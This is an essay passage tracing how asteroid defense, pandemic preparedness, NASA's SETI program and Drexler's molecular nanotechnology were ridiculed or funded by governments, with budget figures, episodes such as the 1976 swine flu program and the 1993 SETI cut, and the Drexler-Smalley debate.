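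On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. According to the House Science Committee's *Private Companies Can Play Key Role Tracking Asteroids* (2013), it injured nearly 1,200 people and caused about $33 million in damage, and nobody had seen it coming. People still joked about asteroids, but now about how poorly prepared the government was. At the hearing where Johnson recalled the giggles, legislators asked what the country would do about an asteroid headed for New York, and NASA's chief, Charles Bolden, answered, "Pray." Courthouse News also recorded a remark that many people think "we can just call Bruce Willis", the star of *Armageddon*.

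NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg connect the decision with growing concern about impacts, to which Chelyabinsk contributed. On September 26, 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide orbiting the larger Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) explained beforehand that the collision should change how long Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit, which telescopes on Earth can measure very precisely.

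Before DART hit the asteroid Dimorphos, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds, and the first measurements showed that the orbit had become 32 minutes shorter. Debris flying off the asteroid had pushed it harder than the spacecraft alone could have. A small push is enough to protect Earth if it comes early enough. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid delayed by seven or eight minutes may miss it altogether. DART does not show that NASA could stop a larger asteroid, since one a kilometer wide would have more than 200 times the mass of Dimorphos. But it gave officials a working defense to fund that did not require a hydrogen bomb. People surveyed by Melamed and colleagues also preferred this method to nuclear explosives.

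### What moved the money

NASA's spending is a rough measure of how seriously officials took asteroid defense. The figures for 1998 and 2004 come from Chapman and Morrison, those for 2009 to 2014 from NASA's inspector general, and the last figure from Melamed and colleagues.

| Year | Approximate annual spending |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.4 million to $1.8 million |
| 2004 | $3 million |
| 2009 | $4 million |
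| 2012 | $20 million |
| 2014 | $40 million |
| 2023 | $138 million (requested) |

The largest proportional jump in funding came before the Chelyabinsk explosion in Russia. In 2010 President Obama had proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA another reason to look for asteroids. The explosion probably helped keep funding growing and made a dedicated office easier to justify.

The Alvarez discovery seems to have been the most necessary step. People had been warning about impacts since at least 1941, but before 1980 their warnings led only to a student project and some novels. The Spaceguard report comes next, because it described a search cheap enough for a few convinced people to start without persuading everybody else. Each asteroid they found then made the remaining work look more ordinary. George Brown's committee mattered because it kept asking NASA for plans the agency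 did not want to write. The comet and the XF11 scare mainly affected the timing, which they could do because a plan already existed. The 1989 near miss was the least necessary, since another asteroid would have come close sooner or later.

Ridicule may have delayed the search by up to six years, from the 1992 report to NASA's promise in 1998. The delay due to ridicule may have been shorter, because NASA was also short of money, Huntress preferred other research, and Teller had given people a respectable reason to stay away.

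The asteroid defense program is still small despite its standing. The $138 million requested for 2023 was about half of 1% of NASA's budget. But the program has proved fairly durable. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget nearly in half while still funding NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find the asteroids that Congress had wanted cataloged by 2020. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026.

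## Why did pandemic preparedness gain standing, and why did it lose some?

Officials already took infectious disease seriously. The influenza of 1918 killed about 40 million people, 550,000 of them in the United States, and every government had health officials whose job was to fight the next outbreak. People mocked only the spending on a pandemic that had not come, and often they just preferred to spend the money on something else. A budget looks the same either way, so we can distinguish ridicule from neglect only by looking at what people said when they attacked the spending.

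### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with influenza. The physician Harvey Fineberg recalled for WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The CDC identified a swine flu virus, which experts took to be the type that caused the 1918 pandemic. That March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American by the end of the year, and Congress provided $135 million.

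The next administration's health secretary asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to work out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a program that continued after the evidence for it had weakened. By late July, nobody in the world had caught swine flu for six months. When Ford asked that month whether anything had changed since March, Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". Both statements were true, but most specialists sensed that the odds were dropping every week. Suppose they had said in March that the virus had a 10% chance of spreading, and that if it was going to spread, there was an 80% chance of seeing new cases by July. With no new cases, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9)).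 Because astronomers had published the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, they could later announce that those odds had collapsed. Cooper had no earlier estimate to lower, and Ford continued the program.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county and nine states suspended vaccination, and reporters began counting deaths nationwide. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people that age get a flu shot, about 100 to 120 will die within a day, even if the shot is harmless. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have anticipated the episode and briefed journalists and doctors beforehand.

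By the time the government stopped the program in December, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a disease that never spread. The government stopped it because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyzes and sometimes kills. Later research put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

People in Washington remembered the program as a "fiasco". Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that it did little harm to the public's opinion of flu shots, since millions of people may have heard of them for the first time. The damage was to opinion among officials, doctors, journalists and members of Congress, whose support any later warning would need. Some of their scorn was fair. The study lists seven faults in the decisions, including overconfidence in theories built on meager evidence and a commitment to deciding more than anyone yet had to.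 Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had come to favor making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have cost much of the same money without injecting anyone unless it did.

### The president's summer reading

In the summer of 2005 President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his staff that the country needed a plan. A bird flu virus called H5N1 was killing about half the people known to have caught it, mostly in Southeast Asia, though it rarely spread between people. On November 1 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. He acknowledged that there was no flu pandemic anywhere in the world, but argued that history gave reason for concern (CIDRAP, University of Minnesota, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005).

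The physician Marc Siegel objected to expensive preparations for an unproven threat. Garrett replied in *Council Fellow Laurie Garrett’s rebuttal to Siegel interview* that Condoleezza Rice had used the same excuse in August 2001 for rejecting a warning about Al Qaeda. Her example shows that unproven threats can be real, but Siegel could have accepted that and still objected, since many others come to nothing. A better reply is that nobody can prove a pandemic is coming until it has begun, and manufacturers then need about six months to make a vaccine.

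Most of the money Bush requested was for things that would take time to produce. Dawn's *Bush seeks $7.1bn for bird flu fight* (2005) lists $2.8 billion for faster vaccine technology, $1.2 billion for 20 million doses of H5N1 vaccine and $1 billion for antiviral drugs. Congress eventually provided $6.1 billion.

A president's support was not enough by itself, because Ford had given his too. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg treat it as obvious that Ford should not have been the public face of the program. A president can win attention for a warning, but then the warning's reputation depends on his. Bush took a smaller risk, because vaccine factories would be useful against other strains and he wasn't asking the whole country to get vaccinated. He also had a motive besides the book. Two months earlier, Hurricane Katrina had shown how badly a president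 could suffer when his government was unprepared.

The planners also got permanent offices. In 2006 Congress created an assistant secretary for preparedness and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines that have no ordinary market. The director of a permanent office asks for money every year, even when the president has lost interest.

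### Rehearsals

Planners also had officials act out disasters. In June 2001 former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, an exercise in which terrorists released smallpox in American shopping malls. The players ran out of vaccine, and the imaginary epidemic reached 25 states. In 2007 the CDC's leaders spent 48 hours on a simulated flu pandemic, and NPR's *In a Pandemic, Authorities Face Daunting Tradeoffs* (2007) reported on it from their operations center in Atlanta. Exercises probably make an unlikely subject less embarrassing, because participants only have to decide what they would do in a disaster, without claiming that it is coming.

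The results of an exercise depend on what its designers assume. In Dark Winter, each smallpox patient infected ten others, while CDC researchers who modeled an attack that same year assumed three. One patient leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at the higher rate and 27 at the lower.

An exercise can also reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. From January to August 2019, the federal health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travelers brought a new influenza home from China and 586,000 Americans died. A draft report that October described how agencies did not know who was in charge and states could not get equipment. The first COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan two months later.

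### Should cities close?

Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, two doctors on the White House team that wrote Bush's plan, wanted to know what the country could do before it had a vaccine. The Boston Globe's *The case against Anthony Fauci* describes how they came across Robert Glass, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories who had helped his teenage daughter with a science project on how infections spread through social networks. He had become interested in social distancing, or keeping people apart by measures such as closing schools. According to a 2020 *New York Times* account, senior officials met the doctors' proposal with skepticism and some ridicule.

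Opponents of distancing also had serious reasons. Howard Markel, a historian of medicine, told The Washington Times (2020) that the "loudest opponent" was his former professor D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Henderson thought distancing was unworkable and wanted to concentrate on vaccines. He coauthored *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006), which warned about the side effects of such measures and concluded that communities cope best with epidemics when normal life is least disrupted. His coauthors Thomas Inglesby and Tara O'Toole took epidemics seriously enough to have helped design Dark Winter.

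Both sides needed evidence, and some came from the 1918 flu pandemic. In 2006 the CDC asked Markel's center to help it study what American cities had done then, according to the University of Michigan's *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions*. Markel, Lipman and colleagues compared 43 cities in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*. They counted the days from when deaths from flu and pneumonia reached twice their normal rate to the city's first school closure, ban on gatherings or compulsory quarantine. A negative number means the city acted before deaths reached that rate.

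| City | Days until first measure | Days of measures, all types added together | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −11 | 73 | 452 |
| St. Louis | 1 | 143 | 358 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 748 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 211 |

Philadelphia and St. Louis became the standard comparison, and a separate 2007 study of 17 cities also contrasted them (Harvard Gazette, 2021). But Grand Rapids was among the slowest cities to act and had the lowest death rate of all 43. Across the 43 cities, the rank correlation between acting late and total deaths was 0.37, so the two rankings share about 14% of their variation, and something other than speed must explain most of the differences in deaths.

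Markel and colleagues also report a much stronger correlation, −0.74, between acting late and how long a city then took to reach its peak in deaths. Some of this correlation would appear even if the measures had no effect, because they counted the time to the peak from the city's own first measure. If a city's deaths were going to peak on day 20 whatever anyone did, its time to the peak would be 15 days if it acted on day 5 and only 5 days if it acted on day 15.

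Barry, the historian whose book Bush had read, also objected. His *Little evidence for New York City quarantine in 1918 pandemic* supported many of the proposed measures but argued that better information contradicted the data on New York, the city that appears to have acted earliest.

The evidence for closures was therefore suggestive but not conclusive. However, it came from schools that mayors had actually closed, so skeptical officials could not dismiss the idea as a teenager's science project. In February 2007, before the 43-city study appeared in print, the CDC issued interim guidance for communities on such measures, matched to the severity of a pandemic.

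### Flu money as pork

In early 2009, Congress was writing a bill of nearly $800 billion to revive the economy, and opponents were looking for items to ridicule. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Senate Democrats, after being mocked for including $475 million to fight smoking and sexually transmitted diseases, removed those programs from the text but kept the money for disease prevention in general.

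The House's 2009 stimulus bill included $900 million for pandemic preparedness. CIDRAP's *Stimulus bill headed for passage minus pandemic funds* (2009) reported that only $50 million survived, for computer security at the health department. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican whose vote the Democrats needed, told the Senate on February 9 that she cared deeply about flu preparedness but that it did not belong in a stimulus bill (Roll Call's *Sen. Collins Defends Role in Axing Pandemic Flu Funds* (2009)). Senator Charles Schumer, a Democrat hoping for more Republican votes, then told reporters that "all those little porky things" from the House bill were gone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Swine flu as pork* (2009) says the cut caused little controversy.

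Schumer's phrase was ridicule, but Collins's argument was about which bill should carry the money, and her vote counted for more. Congress had also refused the same funds before, with no jokes on record. According to CIDRAP, they were in effect the last installment of Bush's $7.1 billion, which legislators had already dropped from the 2008 budget. Neglect explains this episode better than embarrassment does.

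The $870 million would probably have been a good investment. The Monitor cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 could reduce American output by 1% to 4%, or roughly $140 billion to $580 billion at the time. If such a pandemic comes once a century, the expected loss over ten years is a tenth of that, or $14 billion to $58 billion. The spending would then pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 1.5% to 6%, not counting any lives saved.

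In April a new H1N1 swine flu appeared in Mexico and the United States. An editorial in Maine's Sun Journal still defended Collins, noting that the government had spent $7 billion since bird flu had "threatened to spread its evil wings across America, yet never did." Collins's office said there was no evidence that a lack of money had hampered the response. That claim had some support, since earlier appropriations had paid for antiviral drugs for more than 50 million people. But in June Congress approved more than $7 billion for pandemic flu, at least eight times what it had refused to spend in February.

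### "Faked pandemics"

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared H1N1 a pandemic on June 11, 2009. Governments bought huge quantities of vaccine, some under contracts that the declaration triggered automatically, but most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. That December Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". He blamed the influence of drug companies, and PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”* quotes him calling the affair "one of the greatest medicine scandals of the century".

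The assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, to investigate. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) found that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger and had refused to name the experts who advised it or publish their financial interests. It also reported experts' complaints that WHO had dropped severity from its criteria for the highest alert level shortly before declaring that level. Flynn told his committee that this was "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech. The full assembly adopted a resolution on his findings in June.

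Flynn was right about the secrecy. But his own report records more than 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths by April 2010, many of them among young and healthy people. CDC researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. H1N1 was a real pandemic, though much milder than planners had feared. Two Canadian doctors whom Inside Story cites said WHO overreacted because it stuck rigidly to plans written in advance. If the foot-powder experiments are a guide, Wodarg's accusation was likely to do more damage than theirs because it alleged a conflict of interest.

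Flynn warned that lost trust might be disastrous in the next pandemic, which could be worse. France offers some support for this. Its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, but only about six million people took one, and she was ridiculed across the country. France had also stockpiled about a billion surgical masks, but had only 117 million left by early 2020. French governments had other reasons for letting the stock shrink, including a decision to make employers responsible for protecting their own staff, but ministers probably also wanted to avoid the ridicule Bachelot had faced.

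### When success looks like a false alarm

People who prepare for disasters often complain of a preparedness paradox. If their work prevents a catastrophe, the public sees only that nothing happened and concludes that the danger was never real.

The more effective precautions are, the less we can learn about a threat from the absence of a disaster. Suppose a new virus has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts, and officials take measures that would stop a real disaster nine times in ten. No disaster follows. There was a 50% chance that the virus was harmless, and a 45% chance that it was dangerous and the measures worked. The probability that the danger was real is therefore 45 ÷ 95, or about 47%, only slightly lower than before. Someone who forgets about the measures will put that probability at zero.

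The paradox doesn't account for every false alarm. The swine flu of 1976 stopped spreading months before anyone outside a trial got a shot, so vaccination cannot have stopped it. In 2009 most Americans who were vaccinated got their shots after the autumn wave had peaked, and the virus was comparatively mild. SARS in 2003 is a better example of the paradox. It killed about 770 people before health workers contained it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and many people remember it as a scare. Planners who claim credit for every quiet year make their warnings impossible to test. Comparisons like the one between cities in 1918 are more convincing because they include places that acted late.

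Politicians also have little to gain from prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. This problem would exist even if nobody ridiculed preparedness. The CDC's 2011 zombie campaign was one attempt to interest people in preparing when they faced no immediate threat.

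### COVID-19

COVID-19 settled whether a severe pandemic could still happen. It killed more than 1.2 million Americans, more than the 1918 flu did, though the population was about three times as large. BARDA, whose funding Congress had cut in 2009, helped pay for vaccines that reached the public within a year.

Critics now attacked the response and the people who ran it. The Bulwark recounts that on April 17, 2020, less than three weeks after endorsing his own health officials' efforts, President Trump posted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA" and similar messages about Michigan and Virginia. The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, republished the 2006 paper by Inglesby and colleagues as a guide to managing epidemics better, while Inglesby was urging Americans to keep their distance from one another. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans with at least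 a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024. Among Democrats, the October 2024 share was 88%.

Some of this distrust came from how scientists explained their advice. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that they never managed to explain why it kept changing. They had first assumed that the virus behaved like influenza, and then learned that people without symptoms were spreading it. To anyone who heard only the new instructions, the officials seemed to be improvising.

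The rule about standing six feet apart shows how a fair criticism could grow into a dismissal of all pandemic policies. When members of Congress questioned Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease expert, in 2024, he said he knew of no studies supporting that distance. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist complained of "pandemic revisionism", in which people concluded from such exchanges that all the policies were worthless. It pointed out that the CDC, not Fauci, had set the rule, and that distancing had been in the government's plans since 2007. This defends distancing well but the six-foot figure less well, because Howard Koh of Harvard had told the Washington Times in 2020 that, to his knowledge, nobody had stated an explicit six-foot rule before.

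### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

Pandemic preparedness did not get lasting funding even after COVID-19 had shown the danger. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $81.7 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide the money. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025.

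In March of that year the health department began canceling leftover COVID-19 grants to states and cities. A spokesman said the department would no longer waste billions on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) puts the loss to states and local communities since January 2025 at $11.4 billion. The emergency had ended, but health departments had also been using the money for laboratories and disease tracking that they would need in the next one. That August the department also began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines can be redesigned quickly for a new virus, an ability that much of Bush's spending in 2005 was meant to develop.

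CBS News' *New disease threats follow Trump administration's health program cuts* lists threats ranging from screwworm, a parasitic fly, to flesh-eating bacteria. That these threats followed the cuts does not show that the cuts caused them. Preparedness has lost support among the officials who run the programs but kept much of its support in Congress. *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026) reports that legislators last year refused the administration's request to cut tens of billions of dollars from health agencies, and that by October 2026 they were clearly going to refuse again.

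On May 20, 2025, WHO members other than the United States adopted the first international agreement on pandemics, which WHO describes as legally binding. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and the remaining members have kept negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. No country can sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. Countries had hoped to finish it by May 2026. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned them against further delay, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, they aimed for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

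## What happened to ridiculed fields that lost official support?

Asteroid defense and pandemic preparedness both won government money after people had laughed at them. Two other ridiculed subjects lost federal support, or never got it, and have not fully recovered, so comparing AI risk only with the first two could make ridicule seem temporary. One was NASA's search for radio signals from other civilizations, which most scientists who examined it thought was sound. The other was Eric Drexler's plan for machines that build things molecule by molecule. A Nobel Prize-winning chemist thought those machines could not work, and the plan may have failed because he was right.

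### Listening for a narrow signal

In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that a civilization trying to make contact would probably use microwaves, which cross the galaxy without being absorbed by dust. Natural sources spread their radio energy over many frequencies, so a strong signal at a single frequency would suggest a transmitter. The next year Frank Drake listened for such signals from two nearby stars. He found a pattern that looked artificial, but it came from a secret military radar.

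Stephen Garber recounts the political history of NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in a chapter of the agency's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), revised from his 1999 article. A 1971 study proposed a thousand radio dishes, each 100 meters wide, at a cost of $10 billion. According to Garber, people wrongly concluded that SETI required the entire project, so it got no funding for several years. NASA began paying for modest design studies in 1975.

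### The Golden Fleece

That same year Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, began giving a monthly Golden Fleece award for wasteful government spending, which he continued until 1989. The Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter* points out that most of the awards went to mismanagement and pork-barrel projects, and only a minority to science.

Senator Proxmire's Golden Fleece award could do real damage to a scientist. In *What Proxmire's Golden Fleece Did For and To Science*, Irion describes the case of Ronald Hutchinson, a psychologist who studied why rats, monkeys and people clench their jaws. Federal agencies had given him about $500,000 over a decade. Proxmire mocked the work in April 1975, and over the next two years the agencies withdrew their funding one after another. They may have had other reasons, but after ten years of steady support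 the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Hutchinson sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that a senator's immunity for what he says in Congress does not cover his newsletters and press releases.

Proxmire ridiculed SETI in February 1978. In a passage quoted by CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*, he accused NASA of trying to "ride the enthusiasm" for *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. He also argued that astronomers were unlikely to detect a signal, and that if they did, they might be unable to decode it or have no use for it, according to a reader who had received a letter from him (Cosmic Search, *Letters*, 1982).

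NASA asked for $2 million to begin a five-year search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The White House and the committees that authorize NASA's programs approved the request, but the committees that provide the money removed it, according to Cosmic Search's *Let's Get SETI Through Congress*. The design studies continued anyway. NASA's spending on SETI rose from $130,000 in fiscal 1978 to $1.9 million in fiscal 1981, and Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress* accused the agency of continuing a program Congress had refused.

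In 1981 Proxmire, who had already mocked SETI, sponsored an amendment that removed all of its funding for the following year. The astronomer Carl Sagan then met with him and persuaded him that the science was good. Proxmire agreed to stop opposing the program, and Congress restored its funding for 1983. Sagan also got 70 eminent scientists to sign a petition, which the journal *Science* published in 1982.

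### The end of Martian-hunting season

For the rest of the decade SETI was too small to attract much attention. In 1990 the first Bush administration asked to raise SETI's budget from $4.2 million to $12 million so that NASA could start searching in earnest. Representative Silvio Conte said he saw no reason to spend millions looking for aliens when a supermarket tabloid full of them cost 75 cents. Congress provided $11.5 million anyway.

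*NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff said the program's problem was the "giggle factor", because a representative could easily get into the newspapers by linking it with flying saucers. The program was also given a duller name, the High-Resolution Microwave Survey. John Billingham, who had led the campaign for SETI inside NASA, says Congress ordered the change. The search began under that name on October 12, 1992, with one radio telescope in Puerto Rico aimed at promising stars and another in California scanning the sky. NASA planned to run it for ten years for about $100 million.

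On September 22, 1993, Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, offered a last-minute amendment to end NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He argued that the country had to reduce its deficit and that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) reports that the Senate sided with him 77 to 23. The amendment saved $12.3 million in an $87 billion bill, or about one dollar in 7,000. Earlier that week, the Senate had voted 59 to 40 to keep the space station, which was to receive nearly $2 billion.

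Bryan said in a press release, "This hopefully will be the end of Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense." In a statement quoted by Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018), he complained that NASA had spent millions without finding a single Martian. This was a weak objection because the ten-year search was only in its first year.

Bryan would not discuss the matter with the scientists. Jill Tarter, the project scientist, says she and her colleagues tried for more than a year to arrange a meeting. Bryan's office finally called at the last minute, when nobody from NASA was available. Gary Coulter, who managed the program, said every opponent he had known who heard the case for SETI had at least become neutral. Coulter was not impartial, but Proxmire's change of mind fits his claim.

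### Jokes, deficits and missing friends

Garber counts ridicule as one of several reasons SETI lost its NASA funding. Congress was looking for spending to cut. NASA had just fought hard for the space station and a new rocket motor, and its flagship Hubble telescope had a faulty mirror, so its leaders had little influence left to defend a small program. SETI's engineers built much of their own equipment, which saved money but meant no big aerospace company would lobby for them. Astronomers thought of SETI as biology, and biologists thought of it as astronomy, so neither group defended it wholeheartedly.

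Ridicule can't explain when SETI lost its funding. Politicians had been joking about SETI since 1978, and its budget nearly tripled in the year of Conte's remark about tabloids. The pressure to cut spending was new, and it also affected projects that had not been ridiculed. Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar particle accelerator, at about the same time. AIP's *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993) records that the House voted 305 to 123 to reject a compromise on NASA's budget because it would have kept funding a rocket motor project.

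But the deficit doesn't explain why Congress chose SETI, since the saving was trivial. NASA had other small projects without powerful contractors, and cutting one of those would have saved as little but earned a senator no headlines. Most likely, the deficit made Congress want to cut something, and the jokes made SETI the most rewarding thing to cut. Ridicule had also contributed to SETI's lack of allies, which Garber lists separately. When NASA moved SETI into its planetary science division, some scientists there did not want its troubles to taint them.

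### Two searches of the same sky

The asteroid search faced the same agency and Congress as SETI, and some of the same people. George Brown, who championed the asteroid search in the House, also called SETI "valid science". Wesley Huntress, the NASA official who had been unenthusiastic about looking for asteroids, supported SETI in public. In 1993 the asteroid search had less than half a million dollars, far less than SETI. Its small budget may have protected it, because canceling it would have saved taxpayers too little for anyone to claim credit.

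Five years later, NASA promised Congress that it would find nearly all the large asteroids, while SETI still had no federal program. One difference is that an asteroid might destroy a city. Representative Ronald Machtley had said of SETI that the country could not afford to spend money on "curiosity" during a deficit, an objection that did not fit the asteroid search.

The asteroid hunters could also show progress, because they had a reasonable estimate of how many large asteroids there were and could tell Congress what share they had found. A radio search that detects no signals can show almost none. Drake estimated that the Milky Way contains about 10,000 civilizations we could detect. If the galaxy has 200 billion stars, that is one civilization for every 20 million. Astronomers later listened to 800 stars. If Drake's figure is right and the civilizations are scattered at random, the chance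 that even one of those stars has a civilization is about 1 in 25,000. Choosing stars like the Sun should improve the odds, but a hundredfold improvement would still leave them at 1 in 250. Silence from all 800 would therefore be almost equally likely whether Drake was right or humanity was alone. Tarter observed that her program was in the awkward position of asking Congress for more money on the basis of its previous "failures".

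The biologist Ernst Mayr called SETI "hopeless", arguing that only one of some 50 billion species that had lived on Earth had developed technology. Sagan replied that no such argument could replace looking. His reply justifies a search but not any particular budget, and a reasonable legislator could have concluded that $12 million a year was too much. Bryan did not make that case in his jokes. The scientific panels that considered SETI, in 1982 and 1991, recommended it.

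### Donors and a new name

The scientists sought private money. Barney Oliver, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who had worked on SETI for decades, approached people he knew in Silicon Valley, and the nonprofit SETI Institute raised $7.5 million to continue the targeted search through mid-1995. The institute's Project Phoenix, which ran until 2004, listened to about 800 stars on nearly two billion channels each. The institute could not afford to continue the survey of the whole sky.

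Private support was unsteady. Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen gave $25 million in 2001 toward an array of 350 dishes, but the SETI Institute had built only 42 by 2007. It had to shut them down for most of 2011, after California and the National Science Foundation cut their contributions to the site. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million for a ten-year search, about what NASA's search would have cost, and in 2023 the institute received $200 million from the estate of Franklin Antonio, a cofounder of Qualcomm.

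The stigma around SETI continued after the vote. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter says the National Science Foundation's call for proposals explicitly excluded SETI from 1993 until she and Representative Lamar Smith got the ban removed years later. Meanwhile, NASA built up a large program in astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, much of which concerns microbes. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* repeats the gibe that NASA spends billions looking for "stupid" life and almost nothing looking for intelligent life, and names the "giggle factor", the ridicule SETI attracts, as one likely reason. Centauri Dreams' *Putting the 'Giggle Factor' to Rest* (2014) reports that scientists were still contending with it at a congressional hearing that year.

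NASA now accepts proposals to look for "technosignatures" (signs of technology), including the radio signals that Bryan joked about. In 2018 a House bill proposed $10 million for such searches over two years. In Live Science's *Congress Wants to Spend $10 Million to Search for Aliens*, Tarter said that passing it would be a "sea-change". NASA says it is still very much interested, but it has never restarted a program like the one Congress ended. The SETI Institute does receive NASA money, and the NASA Inspector General (2019) notes that the institute's work has expanded to include planets, climate and astrobiology.

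### Assemblers and grey goo

Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed a device called an assembler, which would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a growing object until it bonded. By repeating this step, assemblers could build almost anything with every atom in place. He expected them to cure diseases and help people settle the solar system.

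An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler calculated that if each one copied itself in 1,000 seconds, a single assembler would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours, and the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. People called this "grey goo", and it became for nanotechnology roughly what the paperclip maximizer is for AI risk.

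The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the machines never run short of energy or materials. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth within two days if nothing limited them, but limits have prevented this for more than three billion years. Drexler worried that engineered machines might escape the limits on living things by consuming what bacteria cannot or by having no predators.

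Drexler wanted governments to prepare for the danger and argued that it made research by the United States and its allies more urgent. Others repeated the warning but not the argument for research. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an alarming essay in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of deadly nanomachines.

### The debate with Smalley

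Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanotechnology. He feared that talk of nanotechnology's dangers would turn the public against it. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space because they would themselves be made of atoms. The atoms they carried would also stick to them.

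In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between the two men, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler opened by calling Smalley's fingers argument a "straw man". He wrote that he had never proposed gripping single atoms, only positioning whole molecules, much as enzymes do in living cells.

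Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But the enzymes we know work in water and can only make things that are stable in it. Living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines needed water, they could not build most modern technology, and if they did not, they relied on chemistry that nobody had discovered. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, rightly treated this as a retreat from Smalley's earlier objection about fingers, but the new objection was better.

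Drexler answered that factories were a better model than cells. His machines would use conveyors and computer-controlled arms and contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from vapor, without water. Holding two molecules in the right position would cause the desired reaction and prevent most unwanted ones.

Smalley joked in reply that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. His argument was that all the atoms in two reacting molecules have to move along a particular path, and an arm that controls only the direction of the push leaves most of that movement to chance. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

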